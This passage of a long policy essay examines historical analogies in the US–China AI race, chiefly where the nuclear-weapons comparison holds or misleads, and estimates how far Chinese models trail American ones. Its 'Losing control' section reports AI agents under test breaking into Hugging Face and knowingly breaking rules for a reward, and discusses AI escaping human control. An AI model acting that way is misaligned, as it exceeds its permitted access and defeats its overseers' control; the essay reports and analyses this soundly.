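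This is good evidence that companies use the race story and profit from it, but weaker evidence that the story shaped policy. American chip companies lost a large market because of the October 2022 controls, and several of the officials behind the controls had come from research institutes and government commissions. Transformer argues that interests were at work there too, since two of the institutes that shaped the policy took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. (The same foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's own main funder, as the article discloses.) But if every outcome counts as a victory for some interest, the theory can't be proved wrong and explains little. In May 2025, before the lobbying study came out, Kot called the evidence that technology companies drive the competition anecdotal.

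A speaker in a discussion at Brookings, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. He said the United States does very well when it has a competitor, whether the Soviet Union then or China now, but he did not think rivalry motivated most American policy.

Most of the lobbying also has little to do with memory, because the advertisements and testimony are about China today. Altman's reference to the Manhattan Project is an exception, but even there the problem was his claim about the present. The intelligence officials needed to know whether China had such a project, and a better history of Los Alamos wouldn't have helped them find out.

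### Khong's reply

The best-known answer to the sceptics comes from the American war in Vietnam. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to ask whether analogies shaped the decisions of 1965 or only helped to sell them. He argued that an analogy can do six jobs for someone who has to decide. The comparison with the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, which came up constantly, did all of them:

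1. It defined the situation. North Vietnam was a communist state attacking its southern neighbour, as North Korea had been, and the war was not mainly a civil war.
2. It showed what was at stake, which was much more than one small country.
3. It suggested what to do, which was to send American forces.
4. It predicted success, because American forces had saved South Korea.
5. It made intervention seem right, as the defence of a victim.
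6. It warned of a danger. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, China entered the war and drove them back.

The warning matters most for the argument with the sceptics. Almost everyone around President Lyndon Johnson wanted to contain communism, which is enough to explain why he didn't leave Vietnam, but not what he chose instead. For the air war, his advisers had considered carrying on as before, bombing the North hard and fast, or increasing the pressure gradually. For the ground war that July, the choices ran from withdrawal to calling up the reserves and putting the country on a war footing. Both times Johnson picked something in between. Khong argued that the Korean analogy favoured this kind of option, because officials learned from Korea that they should fight but avoid provoking China.

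Other analogies then in use pointed elsewhere, or nowhere in particular:

| Remembered event | What it suggested about Vietnam | Which option it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war | Resistance, of no particular kind |
| Korea, 1950–53 | Intervention works, but China may enter | A gradual and limited war |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army gets stuck and loses, as the French did | Withdrawal |

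Officials also talked about Korea in private, where they had no voters to persuade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been the State Department official in charge of the Far East when China entered the Korean War, so he knew that danger from experience. A recording that became public after Khong's book further supports his argument. In May 1964 Johnson told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that he had lain awake worrying that Vietnam looked like "another Korea", and that he believed the Chinese were coming in. In that conversation, the analogy made him want to stay out of the war rather than argue for it.

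A sceptic can reasonably reply that Johnson had a domestic reason to choose a quiet build-up. He announced the new troops on 28 July 1965 and signed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, two days later. Calling up the reserves would have meant a fight in Congress just as it was passing his social programme. For the ground war, this motive would have led him to much the same option as the memory of Korea. It explains less well why American pilots in the air war had to stay clear of a zone along the Chinese border.

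The other reply is that officials had reason to fear China even without the memory of the Korean War. China bordered North Vietnam, had an enormous army, and had just become a nuclear power. From 1965 it sent large numbers of anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam. An official who had never thought about Korea might have been just as careful. The documents can show that officials thought about the danger in terms of Korea, which is more than sceptics usually concede, but they can't prove that those officials would otherwise have chosen differently.

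In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum arguing that South Vietnam was not another Korea. In Korea the United States had fought with the backing of the United Nations, for a stable government, against an open invasion, and it had none of these advantages in Vietnam. The memorandum changed very few minds. Khong attributes this kind of stubbornness to people interpreting new facts to fit an analogy they have already accepted. Someone could as easily conclude that Ball's colleagues ignored his attack on the analogy because their decision had never depended on it. Their response fits both explanations, even though a direct challenge to an analogy ought to be one of the better tests of whether leaders reason from it.

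### What an analogy does to an audience

If leaders use history to persuade, historical arguments should persuade people. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested this in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis and the president's decision. Most of the crises were set in 2030. Within each crisis, the decision stayed the same and only the president's reason for it varied.

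Three experiments tested whether historical analogies increase support for a president's response to a foreign crisis. In one story, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some participants also read him comparing the invasion to Hitler's demands at Munich. In another, China was building a base in Panama, and he cited the Cuban missile crisis to justify a naval blockade. In the third, he cited the Bosnian War to justify rescuing the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Across the experiments, an analogy raised the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves.

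But the comparison was with a president who gave no reason at all. In the third experiment, Blair and colleagues tested other reasons a president might give for defending Taiwan. The analogy did better than the president's "gut" feeling but no better than the advice of experts from the Defense and State Departments. Only a few hundred people heard each reason, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that history is especially persuasive to the public. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the published version, adds that the other reasons seem to work in much the same way as analogies, for instance by making people expect success.

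This result confirms that a leader who wants support has a motive to talk about Munich or Sputnik. But if quoting an expert works as well, the need to persuade doesn't explain why leaders so often choose history. Blair and colleagues suggest that analogies may help leaders decide, as Khong thought, or that leaders may overestimate how well analogies persuade. Leaders may also use them to look wise. In their study, analogies raised favourable views of the president's qualities by 14.2 points, about twice as much as they raised approval of his strategy. Part of that gain is nearly automatic, because knowledge of history was one of those qualities.

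In one experiment, a president facing a nuclear crisis with Iran cited Vietnam, or the American war in the Philippines, as a reason not to overthrow the Iranian government, and ordered a limited strike instead. Neither analogy clearly raised approval of the strike. Blair and colleagues think this is because the analogies were reasons to avoid regime change but gave no direct support for a strike. If they are right, Sputnik is a useful analogy for people who want funding for AI research, since more research funding was part of the American response to it. The missile gap is mainly a warning against racing, so opponents of an AI race may need to pair it with an example of a policy that worked, such as the 1963 hotline. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and no one seems to have tested it with AI.

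### What would tell the two apart

A speech about Sputnik is almost no help in deciding whether Sputnik influenced the speaker, because someone who reasoned from it and someone who only wanted to persuade an audience would both give the speech. If the speech is equally probable either way, a historian who starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely should still think so after reading it. A private note in which an official used an analogy to argue against the option that suited his own department would be more helpful. Suppose such notes turn up in 30 percent of the cases where an analogy guided the decision and in 5 percent of those where it didn't. After finding one, the historian should put the odds at six to one that the analogy guided the decision. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why historians should look for evidence that would be surprising if the analogy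 were used only to persuade.

The most important evidence of whether an analogy shaped a decision is when it first appears in the records. If it appears before the officials have settled on an option, it may have influenced them, but if it first appears in the draft of the speech, it almost certainly didn't. The evidence is stronger if the analogy led an official towards a choice that was bad for his budget or his party, or ruled out one that he had favoured. If somebody shows that the past event went differently, an official who was reasoning from it should care, while one who was using it to persuade will find another event.

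Some records of this quality exist for the Cold War. President Kennedy secretly taped his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, when many of them at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites without warning. His brother Robert passed him a note saying that he now knew how Japan's leader had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. The analogy counted against a surprise attack, and the public did not learn of it for years. Blair and colleagues cite Dominic Tierney's finding that Pearl Harbor affected which military options President Kennedy preferred. Yet on the first day of the crisis, Robert Kennedy had also asked whether the United States could "sink the Maine again or something", referring to the warship whose loss in Havana harbour helped to start the 1898 war with Spain. He had used history in private for opposite purposes, and a researcher who found only one of these examples would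 have given too simple an account of how he used it.

Using a historical analogy in private doesn't prove that a leader reasons from it, because people also try to persuade each other in private. Ball was trying to win an argument when he wrote about Korea, and so were the colleagues who disagreed with him. Altman was also speaking privately when he talked about a Chinese Manhattan Project, and he was asking for money. What he said to people who had nothing to give him would be better evidence of his reasoning.

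In May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He saw Google as the rival. The email, which later came out in a lawsuit, predates OpenAI and was sent two years before Altman reportedly used the comparison about China. That counts against the idea that he made it up for the intelligence officials. But it also suggests that he kept the analogy and changed the rival, and the email was itself a pitch to a very wealthy man.

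Much less evidence is available for governments. The United States automatically declassifies most classified papers after 25 years, with many exceptions, so the internal arguments over the October 2022 chip controls may stay closed until the end of 2047. China has no comparable rule for its top leaders' papers. Interviews could provide evidence sooner, while officials still remember what they thought, if interviewers asked them which options they had rejected and why before mentioning Sputnik.

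## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it misleads

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds in several ways, whether leaders use it as a guide or as a talking point. Both could kill people on a scale that few other technologies could. Both come from science with peaceful uses that people want to keep. Each needs a scarce physical input, which is plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb and advanced chips for a leading AI model. Some of the scientists whose work led to each technology also gave early warnings. Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons in 1933, twelve years before any existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, now warn that it could threaten humanity's existence.

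*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that scholars usually justify the comparison on grounds like these. Chakravorti (2026) thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than electrification, partly because the nuclear age also began with brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

These are good reasons to take the risks of AI seriously, but much weaker reasons to copy a nuclear policy, because each nuclear policy depended on a feature of the bomb that AI may lack.

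| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | Policy that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | First test on 16 July 1945 | Steady improvement with no agreed threshold | Sprinting to get there first |
| Purpose | A weapon, with a separate power industry | Uses across the whole economy | Denying the technology to rivals |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | A secret state project |
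| What inspectors can count | Warheads and bomb material | Chips, but not copies of a model | Treaty limits |
| Length of a monopoly | Four years | Often months | Using a lead to dictate terms |
| Source of danger | Deliberate use and accidents | Deliberate use, accidents and loss of control | Relying on the right country to have it first |
| Shared shock | Hiroshima | None so far | A powerful global agency |

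### The finish line

On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. That August, a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the value of nuclear weapons as binary. Even one old bomb transforms a country's position in the world, which isn't true of an old aircraft carrier or AI model.

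AI companies keep releasing slightly better models, and no test marks the moment when a country "has" AI. The lead also changes hands often. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Graylin notes that the most used model on Cursor, a popular coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by conquering its competitor, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Few people who talk about winning the race seem to mean that.

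An AI race could also end without anyone noticing. Iskander Rehman, in a 2025 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that American aircraft could collect radioactive particles from the Soviet test of 1949, and that some senior officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. The first superintelligence would leave no such trace, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether one of them had built it.

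So the argument for racing to a finish line fails for AI as it is now. A better model is still worth having, but for the same reason as a better aircraft or medicine.

### If AI improves itself

The best reply is that an AI able to build its own successor would give the race a finish line again. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could design a more intelligent one. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might restore a binary effect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that companies, including a start-up called Recursive, now openly pursue self-improving AI.

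In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In his example, AI makes research ten times faster. A leader with a six-month head start would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the point where the speed-up began. If the rival then sped up equally, it would remain five years' worth of progress behind, but only six months behind on the calendar. If the leader eventually hit a ceiling, the rival would catch up six months later. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something the rival couldn't undo.

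Some models predict a more extreme outcome, in which AI's capability approaches infinity by a fixed date. They assume that capability *A* grows at rate *kA*^*r*, which produces this result if *r* is greater than 1. Ord objects that the equation leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, or five years. But if every round takes at least a month, capability does not approach infinity by any fixed date.

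Ord thinks each round of AI improvement is likely to have a minimum duration, because training a new model takes months and developing new chipmaking machines can take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a runaway process, so a government might not know that one had begun.

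*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, simulated competition between two economies 4,000 times, giving one a head start of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases involved self-improving AI.

These shares depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. For each run, Sytsma drew a number between −0.3 and 0.5, with all values equally likely, to set whether a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself. Positive values make the lead grow, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-improvement built in from the start. The model also assumes that people keep control of AI. With self-improvement, a hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, much longer than the word "race" suggests. But if the follower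 waited until the leader was five times richer, even its harshest countermeasures prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12 percent of the runs with self-improvement, compared with 93 percent of those without.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound for long, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI needs hardware and electricity, which China can add quickly. They wrote this in May 2026, before the speed-up that Amodei reported. That speed-up makes their point about diminishing returns less convincing, but their point about electricity still holds.

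A lead could also be enormous without being decisive, because the loser might still have nuclear weapons. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance. Some analysts fear that AGI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such searches even if a superintelligence ran them. Rehman adds that AI would also help hide weapons, for instance by controlling underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

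Self-improvement could therefore create something like a finish line, after which the leader can for a time do things that its rival can't stop. That possibility strengthens both the case for staying ahead and the rival's reason to attack first. Its likelihood depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Governments could try to measure that, but the history of the bomb provides no evidence about it.

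### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country that gives up nuclear weapons, or even nuclear power, can still become rich. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that inspectors can distinguish peaceful nuclear work from military work. US energy agreements with nearly 50 countries aim to supply fuel for nuclear power stations without helping anyone make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero are right that inspectors have specific activities to look for, but they exaggerate when they say that separating plutonium from used fuel has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make more reactor fuel.

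Beneficial and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and the same chips can run it for either purpose. A country that gave up advanced AI might also give up much of its future economic growth.

This difference weakens the case for denying AI to rivals altogether. Keeping plutonium from a country protects others and does little harm to its people. An embargo on advanced chips also holds back the country's hospitals and factories, and its government will probably see the embargo as an attack on its economy. Controls limited to military buyers would avoid this if officials could identify those buyers.

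Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting how governments use AI instead of what AI they have. They cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. The naval agreement is the more encouraging example, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking promise. Rules about behaviour still depend on someone noticing violations, and most uses of AI, like hacking, are harder to observe than a ship's movements.

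### Governments and companies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of all the country's bomb material. Companies such as DuPont had built and run plants for the Manhattan Project, but the government was the only customer for that work and could decide how fast it went and whom to tell about it.

AI companies sell to millions of customers and mostly spend their investors' money. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought Washington's habit of citing the Manhattan Project hid this. Because companies build most advanced AI, the American government can't manage its risks the way it managed the bomb's, through secrecy and direct orders.

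The US government could take control of AI development, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, but it would be seizing an existing industry rather than starting a new project, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Its relations with AI companies are sometimes strained, as in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models.

Private ownership also complicates negotiations with China. An American president who promised to slow down would have to make several competing companies keep the promise. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a useful precedent because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. China's companies compete fiercely too, but Graylin notes that the Chinese state can still direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. So a Chinese promise might be easier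 to carry out than an American one, though not easier for outsiders to check.

### Bomb material and chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb. Its inspectors can therefore add up a country's plutonium and know how much missing material should worry them. Ankit Panda, in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that nobody can set such an amount for computing power, because a model's danger also depends on its data, design and training.

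Chips are still AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, so a few governments could restrict the supply. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks that if inspectors concentrated on chips, checking an AI treaty could be no harder than inspections they have handled before. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and smugglers have already taken many to China.

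A bigger difference is that copying a trained model takes only storage space, whereas a second bomb needs as much plutonium as the first. Anyone who has a copy of the model can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. Limits on chips can't reverse the release or theft of a model.

Chip controls can limit how much anyone does with a stolen model, because running a large model for many users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a lot of chips. Critics of the chip comparison tend to overlook this. A criminal with a stolen model and a few chips is dangerous in some ways, but can't use it to do a year's research in a week.

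AI chips also fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium from 1950 is still usable. Meanwhile, better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls delay the spread of a technology rather than prevent it, which seems right. Counting chips is the most useful policy to borrow for AI from nuclear arms control, provided that governments use it to detect and slow the biggest projects and don't expect it to stop the spread of existing models.

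### How long a monopoly lasts

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Monopolies in AI have usually been shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 helped OpenAI's competitors simply by showing that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima showed the Soviet Union that a bomb was possible. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public, but Graylin reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon did about as well on new cybersecurity tests.

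Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and ASML's chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead because the knowledge is embedded in factories and skilled workers. An American lead in chips could therefore last for years even if every lead in AI models disappears within months.

The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than people might expect. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States had about fifty, too few to be sure of winning a war, and did not want to use them over a blockade. Instead, it supplied the city by air for almost a year. The blockade and the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan give little support to the idea that a country could use a lead in AI to dictate terms.

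### Losing control

Nuclear weapons can also cause disasters that nobody intends. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But a bomb has no aims and won't resist being dismantled. Rehman writes that nuclear security is ultimately a matter of controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

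The closest nuclear equivalent is probably the fear, raised by the physicist Edward Teller in 1942, that the heat of an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy all life. Before the first test, his colleagues worked out from known physics that it could not. AI researchers can't do a similar calculation, because nobody has a theory that predicts what a much more capable system would try to do.

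In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. This evidence doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on people, but it makes that concern much less theoretical.

The danger of losing control undermines one of the main lessons of the Manhattan Project, that a terrible technology is safest if the right country gets it first. That lesson made sense when the rival was Nazi Germany, and it still applies to a government that would use AI to conquer its neighbours. But getting AI first wouldn't protect a country from an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten its makers as well as their enemies.

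### A shock that everyone shared

People around the world could see what had happened to Hiroshima, and by January 1946 the United Nations had set up a commission on atomic energy. Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed think an "IAEA for AI" is unlikely without an event comparable to Hiroshima, because governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is.

Experts also disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas no serious physicist in 1946 doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers still divided over whether AI could enter a runaway cycle of self-improvement and how risky that would be.

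Panda thinks AI may never have a moment like Hiroshima, because it could change the world through many small improvements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* suggests comparing AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists developed the theory only in the early 1980s, and they still disagree about how severe the effects would be. If AI is similar, its worst effects may come from many disruptions that reinforce each other, and governments that wait for one unmistakable disaster could act too late.

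But Hiroshima did much less for arms control than this argument assumes. The UN commission achieved nothing. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968. Governments also haven't waited for an AI disaster before talking, since Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue without one. The lack of a shared shock is a good reason not to expect a powerful world agency soon, but it doesn't rule out smaller agreements.

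### What Hatz's defence covers

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite differences like these, which critics often cite to dismiss it. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed the 43 she found. They cover the early years of the bomb, international security, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that these works often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb.

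One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts, such as mutual assured AI malfunction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes from Cold War strategy the idea that a country is safer if it can survive an attack, and applies it to the AI industry. Hatz also describes a study that combined the nuclear security dilemma with models of companies racing for patents. The study found that spending more on safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

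The comparison can also provide warnings. In a 2022 study, Ord noted that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrets will leak and rivals will be too close behind to give them much time. The comparison can also make bold options respectable. American officials seriously proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

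Hatz is right about concepts and bold options, which can be useful even where AI differs from nuclear weapons. "Could our AI industry survive an attack?" is a good question even if AI is nothing like a missile, and studying data centres will answer it. Warnings are harder to defend this way. One work in the review warns that a plan to lock in America's technological lead will look unfair to its rivals, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. This prediction is only as reliable as the comparison between Stalin's position and Xi's.

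The review also can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to give advice about AI, so the review would miss anyone who studied that history and decided it had no lessons for AI. She shows what scholars use the comparison for but doesn't test whether it improves their advice.

Hatz defends how researchers use the comparison. A politician would be misusing her review by citing it to support a forecast that China will sprint for AGI because the Soviet Union sprinted for the bomb. That forecast depends on the two cases being alike in whatever made the Soviet Union sprint. Stalin had seen the bomb destroy two cities, knew that a rival had it and could order his scientists to build one. Chinese leaders have not seen a superintelligence, can't be sure that anyone will build one, and have many other uses for AI. They might sprint anyway,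 but evidence about their spending and orders would be a much better guide than Stalin's decision.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a different reason for relying on nuclear precedents: AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The comparison is therefore a quick way to explain the stakes. But a shared intuition can be wrong, and people are less likely to question one that all their colleagues hold.

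### Electricity, the internet and other comparisons

Researchers at Cambridge have listed 55 analogies for AI. Biology may be the best match for AI's dangers, because germs copy themselves, the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and an organism can escape from people who meant no harm. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing biology's safety rules, under which the most dangerous research must be done in the most secure laboratories. But biology is also the worst precedent for a treaty, because the 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

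People who think the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger usually compare AI to electricity instead. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from cases like this that a country's ability to spread a general-purpose technology through its economy often matters more than inventing it first. Graylin applies this argument to the armed forces. Approving a model for the most sensitive American military work can take more than a year, so the country with the best model may have soldiers using an old one. Reports suggested that the United States planned its recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model.

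Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to factors that are easy to overlook when comparing it to nuclear weapons, such as training, power supplies and how many businesses use AI. It also makes the rivalry look less desperate, because Germany and the United States both grew rich from electricity and it makes little sense to call either the winner.

AI has spread faster than electricity did. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes speed of adoption as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, and it is also the key difference between AI and electricity. ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. Electricity also never helped design a better kind of electricity, so its history can't show what self-improvement would do in AI. Predicting from the history of electricity that AI will take decades to matter is the same mistake as predicting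 from the history of nuclear weapons that China will sprint to develop AI.

The internet is closer to AI than nuclear weapons are in several ways. The military funded its early research, private companies built most of what people use, and software spread across borders at almost no cost. Its history shows how hard it is to add security to a system that billions of people already depend on, and that early leaders can lose their place, since few people still use the search engines and browsers of 1996. Americans who remember the internet as a triumph of light regulation, as Ted Cruz does, tend to leave out the security problems. Criminals and governments have used the internet to do great harm, but its engineers never had to worry that the network itself would resist being switched off.

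## Whether China is racing and whether the belief can cause a race

China's government also seems to see the internet as a precedent for AI. In August 2025 it published a plan called AI Plus, whose name recalls its 2015 Internet Plus programme. Most of the plan is about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. But in 2017 the government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. People who think China is racing tend to cite the 2017 plan, while those who doubt it tend to cite AI Plus.

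The disagreement is partly about what the race is for. There is little public evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. There is good evidence that it wants Chinese models to match the best American ones, and very good evidence that it wants Chinese companies to use AI as widely as possible.

### China's stated aims

China's 2017 AI plan called for the country to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government that sets deadlines for overtaking others is competing by any ordinary standard. But officials wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT came out, and spread its goals across farming, courts, traffic and defence instead of concentrating on one decisive AI system.

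The targets in AI Plus are for how widely AI is used. The Azerbaijani news site Minval, summarising an article in Foreign Policy, reports that the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what that would measure. In January 2026 the government added a goal of 1,000 AI agents for industry by 2027. China could meet all these targets with models a year behind the best, which suggests that having the best model isn't Beijing's main concern.

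China's published plans don't rule out a secret one. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its programme. But a secret project to reach superintelligence first would need a huge number of advanced chips. China has roughly a sixteenth of America's computing power, so the government would have to take those chips from companies that are already short of them.

Some Chinese executives do talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in a September 2025 speech that AGI would be only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has long said that his company is aiming for AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that such talk was starting to spread in China. Wu's company sells cloud computing, so he had the same reason as his American counterparts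 to make big promises. His speech shows that Chinese companies share the ambition, but not that the Communist Party does.

The armed forces are a better place to look for an arms race in the ordinary sense. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligentised" warfare, and Chinese military researchers have written about American military AI for years. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a chatbot for military intelligence from an old version of Llama, a model that Meta lets people download for free. That version was well behind the best models. The Chinese and American armed forces can compete hard over drones and targeting without either needing to reach superintelligence first.

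### How far behind China is

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best American models. He took Kimi's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one that its owner keeps on its own servers, had scored as high. That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

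The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so someone could use the same chart to say that China was two months behind or that the gap had grown by almost half in a month.

Other researchers have mostly found a longer lag. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a cybersecurity comparison by the research group Epoch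 AI.

| What the comparison uses | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| UK AI Security Institute estimate, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | NDTV |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
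| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

A company can train its model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates the model's score. Tests with secret questions are therefore a better guide to how models handle new problems, and open models are twice as far behind on them as on tests with public questions.

Two indexes from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, can give different impressions of the gap between Chinese and American models. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi scored 337 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 and 65 on the company's other main index, which makes the gap look much wider. The company had recently changed that index, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added, such as one that measures how often a model makes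 things up.

All these figures compare models that people can download with models that they can't, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. ByteDance, for example, doesn't offer the model behind Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, for download. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Private models could make the true gap longer or shorter, depending on which country's companies are holding back more.

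The trend is also unclear. The UK institute estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by the middle of 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that it might widen to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, which had reportedly led Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, to delay releases.

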